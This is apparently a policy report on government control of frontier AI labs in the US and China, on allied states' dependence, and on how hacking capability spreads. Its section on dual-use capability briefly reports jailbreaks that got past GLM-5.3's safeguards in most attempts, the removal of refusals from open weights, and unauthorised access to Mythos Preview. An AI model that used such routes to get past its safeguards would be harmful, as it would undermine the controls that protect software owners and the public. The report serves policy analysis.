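Under the Invention Secrecy Act, the US government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret if publication would harm national security. An inventor who publishes anyway can lose the patent and go to prison. Thousands of these orders are in force. They would have little effect on a frontier laboratory, which protects its weights and best training methods by keeping them secret and has no need to describe them in a patent.

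Classification has a similar gap, because a president can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. That includes work done under a secret contract but not a private company's own research. The main exception is information about the design of nuclear weapons, which Congress made secret from the moment it is created, even by a private person. Congress has passed no comparable law for AI.

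Such a law would raise free-speech questions under the First Amendment, especially if it stopped a developer from publishing model weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech, but would include speech protections in any licensing system regardless. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

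### Shares and takeover

In August 2025 the U.S. government turned grants for Intel into a stake of about 10%. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. A similar stake in Anthropic's ordinary shares would not let the government choose directors, since the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board and the founders' special share can decide the other seats. The "golden share" that Trump obtained in U.S. Steel, also in 2025, gives the government more control. This single share carries a veto over particular decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. A golden share in a laboratory could let the government veto the sale of weights or the release of a model. U.S. Steel and its Japanese buyer accepted those terms to get the president's approval for their merger, so a laboratory with no merger pending would have less reason to agree.

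Nationalisation means the state takes ownership of a company or its assets. The US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation, which for a leading laboratory would probably come to hundreds of billions of dollars. A president also needs legal authority to take the company. In 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no power to do so. He would probably have won if Congress had passed a law authorising the seizure.

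### Why an order may not give working control

A government needs much less skill to switch a model off than to run one. Lutnick stopped Fable 5 with only a letter, but Anthropic's engineers produced the fix that persuaded him to lift the order. As Rozenshtein warned at the time, the letter could bar some of the researchers best placed to repair the fault, because they were foreign nationals. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees two weeks later, though only for Mythos 5.

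A government could seize a laboratory's model weights and data centres, but it could not make the researchers stay. The Defense Production Act expressly excludes employment contracts from the orders a president can impose. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, employees threatened to leave. A government would face the same problem, and more so because many of the staff come from abroad and some object to military work. It would own the laboratory's existing models but might struggle to train their successors.

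Judging a model also takes expertise. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubt that CAISI has enough resources to review every model, and cite a recent three-month period in which companies released six. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government uses emergency controls and private pressure because it lacks both a standard way to assess models and a proportionate remedy for problems it finds. An official who cannot tell a minor jailbreak from a serious one will probably either do nothing or shut the model down entirely.

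Courts limit the government too, but slowly. Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours, while its lawsuits over the supply-chain designation took about six months to reach their main rulings. A laboratory could lose its customers before winning such a case. The delay gives officials more practical power to interrupt a company's business than their legal position would suggest, but not much more power to direct it.

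### Whether states always take control

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would be running some form of advanced AI project by 2027 or 2028. People who make such predictions reason that no state leaves a decisive military technology in private hands, and their usual example is nuclear weapons.

Nuclear weapons are a special case, because the state paid for the bomb from the start and was its only possible customer. The Army ran the Manhattan Project from 1942, and in 1946 Congress gave the government ownership of all the country's bomb-grade material and the plants that produced it. There was no private nuclear industry to take over. Even so, the Army relied on companies for expertise it lacked. DuPont built and operated the plutonium works at Hanford in return for its costs plus a fee of one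 dollar.

Telephones are a closer parallel to AI, since private companies had built a large civilian business before the state stepped in. In August 1918, with authority from Congress, Woodrow Wilson put the American telephone and telegraph system under the Post Office, though the companies' managers mostly kept running it. The government raised prices, the public disliked the arrangement, and the companies got their networks back a year later. The federal government then relied on regulation instead, and in 1994 it required phone companies to build networks that the police could tap. Britain took over most of its telephone system in 1912 and sold it in 1984, so even state ownership that lasts decades can be reversed.

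Governments lost control of public-key encryption even though a government agency invented it first. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had worked it out by 1973 and kept it secret. It lets two people who have never met exchange coded messages, and most online shopping now depends on it. American academics found the idea independently and published it in 1976. In 1978 the NSA had a secrecy order placed on a Wisconsin professor's encryption device, then backed down within months after he went public. In the 1990s the US government promoted a chip that would have let it decrypt any conversation the chip encrypted, but hardly anyone bought it. Export rules on encryption lasted longer. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that encryption source code was protected speech, and although the court later agreed to rehear the case, the government relaxed the rules in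 2000.

So the strong form of the prediction is wrong. States usually try to gain some control over a technology that matters to their defence, such as a way to monitor it, use it first or keep it from enemies, and the June order was one such attempt. How well they succeed seems to depend on what there is to seize. Bomb-grade uranium, which is scarce, bulky and useless to ordinary customers, is easier to control than an encryption method, which anyone can copy. Frontier AI resembles both, because officials can find and count the data centres needed to train and serve the largest models, but the weights fit on a few hard drives.

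A war or a serious AI accident might still lead Congress to authorise a takeover of private laboratories. If it went as it did in 1918, mostly the same people would initially continue to run them.

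## China's mixed system and the dependence of allied states

American AI labs and the American government are separate enough to take each other to court. The separation is less clear in China, where AI companies raise private money and compete for customers, but the state also invests in them, subsidises them and has more ways to influence them.

### Who pays for Chinese frontier AI

China's biggest technology companies pay for AI out of their other businesses, much as Google and Meta do. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, earns most of its money from online shopping. In February 2025 it said it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, can draw on its advertising revenue.

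Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of his hedge fund, High-Flyer. In October 2026 DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion from the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). American laboratories can raise much more. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Anthropic raised $65 billion in one round in May, and they put private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion for 2025.

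Two smaller Chinese developers, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and MiniMax, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and each raised more than half a billion dollars.

The state provides much of its money through guidance funds. A ministry or city puts up part of the capital, invites state companies, banks and private investors to add to it, and has managers invest the total in industries the government favours. The central government set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan in January 2025. Cities often hope their funds will attract jobs and offices as well as make a profit. Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, took money in 2025 from investors backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. Local governments also reduce companies' costs directly. Shanghai and Shenzhen, for example, issue vouchers that cover part of a company's compute bill.

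The state's share of spending on frontier AI in China is hard to estimate because the announced size of a guidance fund usually includes money not yet raised, and investment figures leave out cheap electricity and office space. But Alibaba's spending plan alone is about six times the size of the national AI fund, so companies probably pay for most frontier work.

### Military-civil fusion

Chinese leaders have long tried to get more out of the civilian and military economies by linking them. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the policy to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a main part of his defence policy. Fusion also opens military purchasing to civilian companies so that the People's Liberation Army (PLA)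 can use the technology they develop. Officials now use the phrase less in public, but their aims seem not to have changed.

Companies have commercial reasons to take on military work. It can pay better than civilian sales, where competition keeps profits down, and a firm that does well on a public contract may get unadvertised ones from the PLA. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes subsidies and tax incentives for civilian firms that adapt their products for military use. Many projects have short deadlines, so the PLA can test ideas cheaply without waiting for a breakthrough.

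The PLA also publishes surprisingly explicit requests. *China's Military AI Wish List*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists systems that recognise people by their walk, tools that recover deleted data, and software for making and detecting deepfakes. CSET thinks the PLA gives so much detail to reach commercial suppliers outside the traditional arms industry. The US Air Force's open competitions for small firms had a similar purpose.

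### What the contracts show

The best public evidence on who supplies this technology is the study by McFaul and colleagues, also for CSET. They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The notices name 1,560 winning organisations. The researchers examined the 338 that had won at least two contracts and classed companies that did not report being state-owned as "nontraditional vendors". There were 243 of these, or 72% of the 338.

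| Type of supplier | Contracts won | Known value | Share of known value | Average contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State-owned enterprises | About 410 | $242.9 million | 63% | $747,000 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 764 | $100.8 million | 26% | $170,000 |
| Research institutions | 423 | $43.4 million | 11% | $161,000 |

The figure of 410 is an estimate based on the average contract value and the share of notices that give no price. On that basis, nontraditional vendors won nearly half of the contracts in the table but only about a quarter of the money. State companies still win the larger contracts. The China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, which makes radars, drones and command systems, won 90 contracts, and 11 of the 15 most successful suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutions tied to the defence sector.

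Nontraditional vendors won 61% of their bids, compared with 63% for state-owned companies. McFaul and colleagues take this as a sign of real competition in a market that state companies used to dominate. The evidence is weak because each notice lists only the three most competitive bids, so the losses of a private firm that regularly finished fourth would not be counted.

The label "nontraditional" also covers some companies with close links to the state. The most successful of them, with 20 contracts, was iFlytek Digital. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that helped build state surveillance systems in Xinjiang and Tibet. iFlytek sold its shares in 2021, but the new owners included its own executives. The researchers accept that many other vendors almost certainly have hidden or informal ties of this kind.

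The ownership figures leave out organisations that won only one contract, which together won roughly 1,260 of the 2,857 contracts (44%). Many of them may be small private firms, since three quarters of the suppliers with two to nine contracts were nontraditional vendors. If so, the private share by number is higher than the table shows.

A bigger problem is that the dataset contains no classified contracts, and the PLA probably keeps its most sensitive work secret. The 2,090 notices with prices add up to $535.5 million over two years, less than half the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract, while China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military. "AI-related" is also a broad category that includes virtual reality, logistics software and robots as well as language models. The study is good evidence that the PLA buys from many newer companies, but it cannot show how much the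 PLA relies on frontier models or whether private investment has let the state spend less of its own money.

### Does Beijing command its companies?

American officials and commentators often say that a Chinese company has to do whatever the Communist Party wants, and there is a strong case for this view. Large companies have party committees, and state-backed funds hold 1% "golden shares" in parts of ByteDance and Alibaba, which can come with a seat on the board. A 2017 law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, two days before trading was due to start and shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in public. A Chinese laboratory that refused the army's terms could not expect a judge to protect it the way Judge Lin protected Anthropic.

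But the power to give orders does not explain how most decisions are made. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2024) traces the origins of China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Both began with the party's long-standing concern about what people see online. Mid-level officials, academics, journalists, engineers and policy researchers at technology companies then argued over the rules and helped shape them. The party had chosen the problem, but companies had some influence over how the state regulated them.

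Talks about restricting foreign access to Chinese models followed a similar course. The commerce ministry led the talks, which began in June 2026 and included Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from a light registration requirement to keeping the best future models inside China. Trivium China, a research firm, described officials as trying to balance the models' competitiveness against the security risks. The months of such meetings suggest that the government had not already decided what it wanted.

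The military offers companies subsidies to bid, which also suggests that the government cannot get good software simply by ordering it. Beijing can probably make any one company comply on a matter it cares about, but it still depends on engineers and managers for ideas, and its own agencies often disagree about what they want. A foreign government planning for a crisis may reasonably give more weight to Beijing's power over individual companies than to these limits.

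### The October 2026 export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry (MOST) proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to their export control list. The list was last revised in their *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). Companies may not export prohibited technologies and must go through an official review to export restricted ones.

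The table below combines the ministries' proposals as reported by the state-run Global Times in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) and by AsiaOne in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

| Technology or activity | Treatment in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Large models trained on the most sensitive national data; agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work | Prohibited |
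| Large models trained on "important data"; design of advanced stacked AI chips; voiceprint recognition | Restricted |
| Open-source exports; Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad | Simplified licensing |
| Use of a model through a website, an app or a programming interface | Not covered |
| Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Not covered |

The American order of June 2026 cut people off from a running service. The Chinese draft is almost the reverse, because it covers the transfer of the model itself but not the use of running services. A foreign ministry that uses DeepSeek's website would notice no change. If the ministry planned to download the next DeepSeek model and run it on its own machines, Beijing could stop the release. Beijing could not take back the copies of earlier models that people already have.

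Companies have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement, even though the rules are not yet final. Within a week, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process. According to Yicai's *MINIMAX* (2026), MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its registration covered the open-source release and overseas licensing of recent models and some it expected to release. So the ministry evidently treats publishing a model's weights as an export, and it can learn about releases in advance. The quick registrations suggest that officials did not examine these models for long.

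The commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain free to export and the proposal does not target any country. One stated aim of the proposal is to stop the spread of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. Cui Fan, a professor quoted by Global Times, adds a commercial reason, saying the catalogue helps prevent foreigners from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technology.

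How much Beijing could withhold depends largely on what counts as sensitive data. Chinese law defines the most sensitive category in general terms, such as national security and the lifelines of the economy. A model of any size would be restricted if it were trained on "important data", the next category down. Officials could therefore stop a particular release by counting more of its training data as sensitive, without changing the list. They also have a reason not to restrict releases, because low prices and free downloads have won Chinese companies many users abroad.

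### States without a frontier laboratory

Most other countries have to get their frontier AI from the United States or China. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which found that the two countries control about 90% of the compute for developing and running frontier models. The two countries also produced all 50 top-ranked models.

A government that uses an American chatbot depends on American companies in at least three ways. The laboratory that developed the chatbot can change its terms or close an account. The cloud company that runs the model holds the government's data, and under a 2018 law American courts can order the company to hand over data even if it is stored abroad. The chips usually come from an American designer, and the US government can limit how many a country may buy.

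In January 2025, the Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which gave 18 close allies easy access to chips, almost completely barred countries under arms embargoes from getting them, and set limits for everyone else, including some allies who were unhappy with this. It also controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration cancelled the framework in May 2025, before its main rules took effect.

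The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe two kinds of power that come from owning the hub of a network. The owner can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). Their examples were bank messaging and the internet, but Woodward and Rogoyski think the same applies to frontier AI.

The United States also depends on allied states to some extent. American laboratories earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and would lose money by cutting off foreign customers. The United States and China both need chips made in Taiwan, and the most advanced chip factories need machines from the Dutch company ASML. A small country can therefore control a chokepoint, though the Netherlands would suffer serious harm if it used its own against the United States.

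### What foreign users lost in June

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access without warning and usually without a right to compensation. Customers who used the models through a large cloud company also lost access, because the order applied to Anthropic itself. President Emmanuel Macron of France publicly warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

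Woodward and Rogoyski write that some companies had already built the models into their work and had to stop mid-task. The damage was probably modest, since the models had been out for only three days and the order did not cover Anthropic's older models or other companies' models. A similar order against a model that a hospital system had used for two years would be far more serious.

Other governments may worry more about how access returned than about the interruption itself. The exemption of 26 June let approved American institutions use Mythos 5 again while foreign customers waited. An American government could ask an ally for concessions in exchange for such approval. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted limits on its technology cooperation with China as part of a deal that gives it American chips.

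### What independence costs

Governments have responded in several ways. Most of the costs below are Woodward and Rogoyski's rough estimates.

| Response | Cost | What the state gains | What it still needs from abroad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train a national frontier model | $1–3 billion per model by late 2027, plus data centres at nearly $40 billion a gigawatt | Control over development, access and use | Chips, and probably researchers |
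| Run an open-weight model on domestic machines | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Control over access and use | Chips and new models |
| Share compute with neighbours | About $3–5 billion for each large site | A share of the machines | Chips, and the partners' agreement |
| Build up domestic defence companies | Often hundreds of millions of dollars each, partly from private investors | Software and weapons under national law | Often chips, and sometimes models and investors |

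Almost no country can afford to develop frontier AI independently. The cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so a country that paid for one model would soon need to pay for a much more expensive one to keep up. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state other than the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier capability.

Some very rich governments are trying to build their own advanced AI, but they still rely on American technology. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. It has its own Falcon models and plans a campus with five gigawatts of capacity, but the chips are American and come with American conditions. Saudi Arabia's state company HUMAIN, which has more than $100 billion of planned investment, is taking a similar approach. About 70% of the national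 projects that the Center for a New American Security tracked had a foreign partner, usually an American one. A country that builds a data centre to avoid relying on American cloud companies may become more dependent on American chipmakers.

Open-weight models offer much more independence for the money. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. If each takes up one byte, the model needs 2,800 gigabytes of memory. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so 35 chips could just hold one copy. Large clusters cost $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, which puts the price of 35 chips at $1.1–1.8 million. A government would need many copies, spare memory and staff to serve a whole civil service, but the total would still be a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs a few million dollars more.

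No foreign government can switch off a model that a country runs on its own machines, but new versions still depend on the developer and its home government. The supply of good open-weight models could shrink, because Beijing may restrict exports of Chinese models and Washington has reportedly considered restricting access to them. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep the weights they have lawfully downloaded, along with the machines to run them, and not to assume that the weights will remain available for download.

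An older or weaker model is enough for much everyday work, including sorting security alerts and deciding which software to repair first, but it may not protect against an attacker with a better one. British and American government testers ran Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into completely. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. The American models ran without some of their usual safeguards, so an ordinary customer might have got less out of them. Even so, a country that relied on Kimi K3 to test its defences would probably have missed weaknesses that a better model could find.

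Countries that share compute can afford machines that none of them would buy alone. The European Union wants to raise €200 billion for AI and to build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. All five together would have fewer chips than Colossus 2, a single SpaceXAI site with some 550,000. European industry also pays roughly twice the American price for electricity. The gigafactories could still train useful specialised models and run many copies of open-weight ones. The countries sharing them would have to agree in advance on who gets to use the machines in an emergency, when all might want them at once.

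Other countries have chosen narrower goals. India supports models such as Sarvam, trained on Indian languages for use in schools and health care. Japan pays for a few domestic models and some compute as a fallback while it keeps buying from abroad. Kenya offers foreign companies geothermal power for their data centres, which brings in investment but leaves the platforms and hardware under foreign control.

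Defence companies may be the most promising route for Europe, because armies need a lot of software that has little to do with frontier models. Katja Bego of Chatham House, a London think tank, argues this in a 2026 paper on defence technology investment. She thinks smaller countries are better placed to compete in spreading AI through the economy and finding uses for it than in building the best AI. Venture-backed defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion in the first ten months of 2025, more than twice the total for 2024. Germany's Helsing, which makes AI software for drones and fighter aircraft, raised €600 million in June 2025 from investors led by the investment firm of Spotify's founder, Daniel Ek.

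Maven's history partly supports this argument, since much of the gain there came from combining data and from computer vision. But Bego calls her conclusions speculative, and military orders are a slow way to build a civilian AI industry. European governments would also depend on a few domestic companies, whose owners could refuse to allow certain uses or sell to a foreign buyer, though the owners would be subject to those governments' laws. Bego also warns that countries pursuing self-reliance could end up with incompatible systems. That could offset some of the benefit of buying at home for NATO members that expect to fight together.

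## How dual-use capability spreads to rivals and non-state groups

Open-weight models give smaller states some independence, but criminals and hostile armies can download them just as easily. So far this matters most for hacking. A model that a company trains to write software for paying customers can also find flaws in other people's software, even if the company did not intend it to.

### From writing code to breaking it

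Laboratories improve a coding model by giving it unfinished or faulty programs and rewarding it when its version passes a set of tests. This requires the model to work out how code will handle input its author didn't expect. Security researchers do much the same when they look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an outsider make a program misbehave. An attacker then needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to gain something, such as control of the machine. Writing an exploit is also a programming task whose success is easy to check.

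Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, measured how well Kimi K3.1 Pro could write working exploits and deliberately reduced that ability before publishing the weights (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The Next Web (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training. By Moonshot's own figures, the model's score on one hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model. The model therefore kept about five-sixths of its improvement, presumably because that part came from general training that made it better at programming and reasoning.

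A model that programs well does not automatically have the most dangerous skills. The previous model, Kimi K3, did well on general tests in July 2026. But NIST, the US standards institute that houses the government's AI testers, found that it never hijacked its target in 41 attempts at a hard exploit test, while the strongest models succeeded in about 20. Some companies also deliberately train models to hack, because customers will pay to find their own flaws before attackers do. Z.ai (Zhipu) had its GLM-5.3 practise security tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

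### Who got the dangerous part of Claude

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. Through a scheme called Project Glasswing, it gave access and up to $100 million of free use to around fifty organisations that maintain important software, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, reports that the scheme uncovered more than 10,000 vulnerabilities and gave defenders a head start.

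Sceptics suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating the danger of its Mythos model to advertise it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined results from about fifteen tests and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of three to thirteen months. Most of those tests measure how well a model writes exploits.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. In May, 21 large organisations disclosed serious flaws at more than three times their 2025 rate, but they had also just received a lot of money to look for them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program that other AI tools had already examined. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantage in this work may be that it raises fewer false alarms, which saves human reviewers time.

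In June, Anthropic found a way to sell everyone access to most of what its new model can do. If a request to Claude Fable 5 appears to involve hacking, dangerous biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model, a less capable Claude model answers instead. Approved users of Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, are exempt from some of these restrictions.

Until the Commerce Department intervened, Anthropic decided who got the full version. It reportedly turned down a member of a Chinese think tank, and European banks complained about being left out. A government controlling the same model would have faced similar choices, though it might have put its own agencies and allies ahead of private firms. Bloomberg also reported that a few users of a private chat group got past Anthropic's controls and into Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement.

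The restricted release gave defenders a little under five months before GLM-5.3's weights came out in August. Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 similarly skilled at building exploits. They found that simple techniques got around its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains from that comparison, but it also acknowledges that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

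Defenders used only part of the time they had. According to the security researcher Patrick Garrity, by September organisations had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos had found, because people still have to confirm each flaw and test the repair.

Z.ai also restricted its release at first, giving selected security partners early access and withholding the weights for two weeks. A developer that plans to publish its weights can only delay wider access, and two weeks is very little time to fix software.

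### Six routes out of a laboratory

The obvious way to judge whether private funding speeds up the spread of these abilities is to compare it with secret state programmes, which also leak. Spies inside the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union test an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States.

**Open-weight release** is the fastest way for capability to spread, and it happens mainly because of private money. Companies give away their best models to attract developers and put pressure on competitors, while a secret programme has no reason to do so. Moonshot and Z.ai publish their models' weights, and Amazon published those of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026.

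The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains the risk of open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The developer cannot recall a published model, and anyone with the weights can often train away its refusals. The open-weight models that AISI tested refused few requests even without such training. AISI also lists benefits, such as private hosting and safety research.

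**Paid access** also spreads capability faster than a secret programme would, because a laboratory that needs revenue has to let strangers use its model. But the company keeps records of that use and can cut it off. Anthropic detected the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 by monitoring how customers used Claude, and it closed the accounts. When an attacker runs a downloaded model, the developer has no such records. Illegal resellers weaken this protection by passing access on to people the company has never checked.

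**Training on another model's outputs**, or distillation, depends on paid access, because rivals can use the answers a model gives the public as training data. A secret programme would not give rivals these answers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain K3's uneven results, if Moonshot trained it mostly on Claude's answers about programming and general knowledge rather than hacking.

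Moonshot denies copying and credits its own changes to the model's design, according to 佘 (2026) in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved even after American laboratories strengthened their defences against distillation. That is some evidence that Moonshot can make progress without copying, but it doesn't show how the company trained K3. Fable had been on sale for about a month at most when K3's weights came out, so any copying from it must have been quick.

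**Stealing model weights** is probably easier from a company than from a well-run secret state programme. A laboratory serving millions of customers keeps copies of its model on many machines, often in other companies' data centres, and commercial pressure leaves it less time for security checks. A state can isolate its computers and employ only people with clearances. But a laboratory has plenty of money for security and a strong commercial reason to protect its most valuable asset.

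States have also failed to keep hacking tools secret. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools that the US National Security Agency had developed. North Korean hackers then used one in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to selected researchers, and somebody posted a copy online about a week later.

**Chip sales** spread the means to train and run models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Chipmakers earn more when they can sell to more countries, and Nvidia has lobbied against limits on sales to China. But American companies buy so many of the newest chips that fewer are left for anyone else.

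On balance, private funding has probably sped up this route too, because it created a world market in AI chips that a secret programme would not have needed. Governments do not always want to slow the trade. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its fairly advanced H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

**Staff movement** spreads knowledge that published models do not reveal, such as which experiments failed. California does not enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor, and laboratories offer researchers enormous pay to move. Yao Shunyu, for example, left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at China's Tencent in 2025. States can bind their scientists to secrecy for life but cannot always stop them from leaving. Qian Xuesen, who worked on American rockets during the Second World War, left for China in 1955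 after years under suspicion and led its missile programme.

Private funding speeds up most of these routes, though weights stolen from a state would be just as easy to copy. Private companies also give governments and outside testers more evidence of what has spread, because they sell or publish their models openly.

### The measured lag

Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best public closed models on 3 December 2026. He counts the days since a public closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on a broad index of test scores. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level of Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and it grows by a day every day until another open-weight model does better. The leading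 American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The gap between open-weight and closed models looks longer in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of cyber tests, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April) (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The leading closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

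Testers from both governments examined the previous version, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, and found different gaps. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the American results.

| Source | Ability measured | Lag of the open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
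| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 months |

CAISI found a shorter gap in hacking than in general ability, the reverse of what the two most recent figures suggest. One laboratory's priorities can therefore matter as much as any general difficulty in catching up on hacking. The starting dates differ too. The six-to-seven-month figure counts back from mid-October, and counting back from the day GLM-5.3's weights came out would have given about five months. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the lag may have shortened, but these few results don't establish a steady trend.

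All the public comparisons exclude models that laboratories have not released publicly. Raschka's count starts when a model goes on public sale, so it excludes the two months when only Anthropic and its partners could use Mythos-level models. A rival could be three months behind the best public models and considerably further behind what a laboratory or its trusted partners already have.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, provides a way to picture what a few months mean. It measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, using the hours a skilled person would need. METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, finds that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. A leader that is *m* months ahead can then handle tasks longer by a factor of:

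2^(*m*/3.6)

The best public models handled tasks of up to 27 hours in November. A model three months behind would manage tasks of about 15 hours (27 divided by about 1.8), and one seven months behind would manage about 7 hours (27 divided by about 3.85).

The calculation is only illustrative because it combines separate measures. METR's tasks mostly involve software development, Raschka's index covers many abilities, and Epoch AI's cyber tests concentrate on exploits. A model can fall further behind on long tasks than on short ones, as GLM-5.2 did in AISI's tests. An attack that takes four times as long is also not necessarily four times as harmful.

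### The attacks of autumn 2026

For most of 2026, the rise in vulnerabilities found and fixed was much clearer than any rise in attacks. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, notes that software makers were releasing fixes at record rates and that attacks had not yet risen to match. In late September, Dave Chismon, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders. One reason is that a criminal can let an AI agent try things until something works, while a hospital's technicians may need permission to interrupt a system that doctors are using.

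By November the agency was reporting "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining automated hacking software with cheap open-weight models or access bought from illegal resellers. They were working faster and at lower cost, but the agency said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel".

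The agency gave no count of attacks and no estimate of how many would have happened without AI. Some of the rise could come from investigators getting better at recognising when attackers have used AI. A few weeks earlier, when the NCSC published its annual report, experts had still seen no rise in exploitation to match the surge in discovered flaws, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The agency's finding and the experts' observation can both be true if attackers used AI for more of their existing work before the total number of successful attacks rose much.

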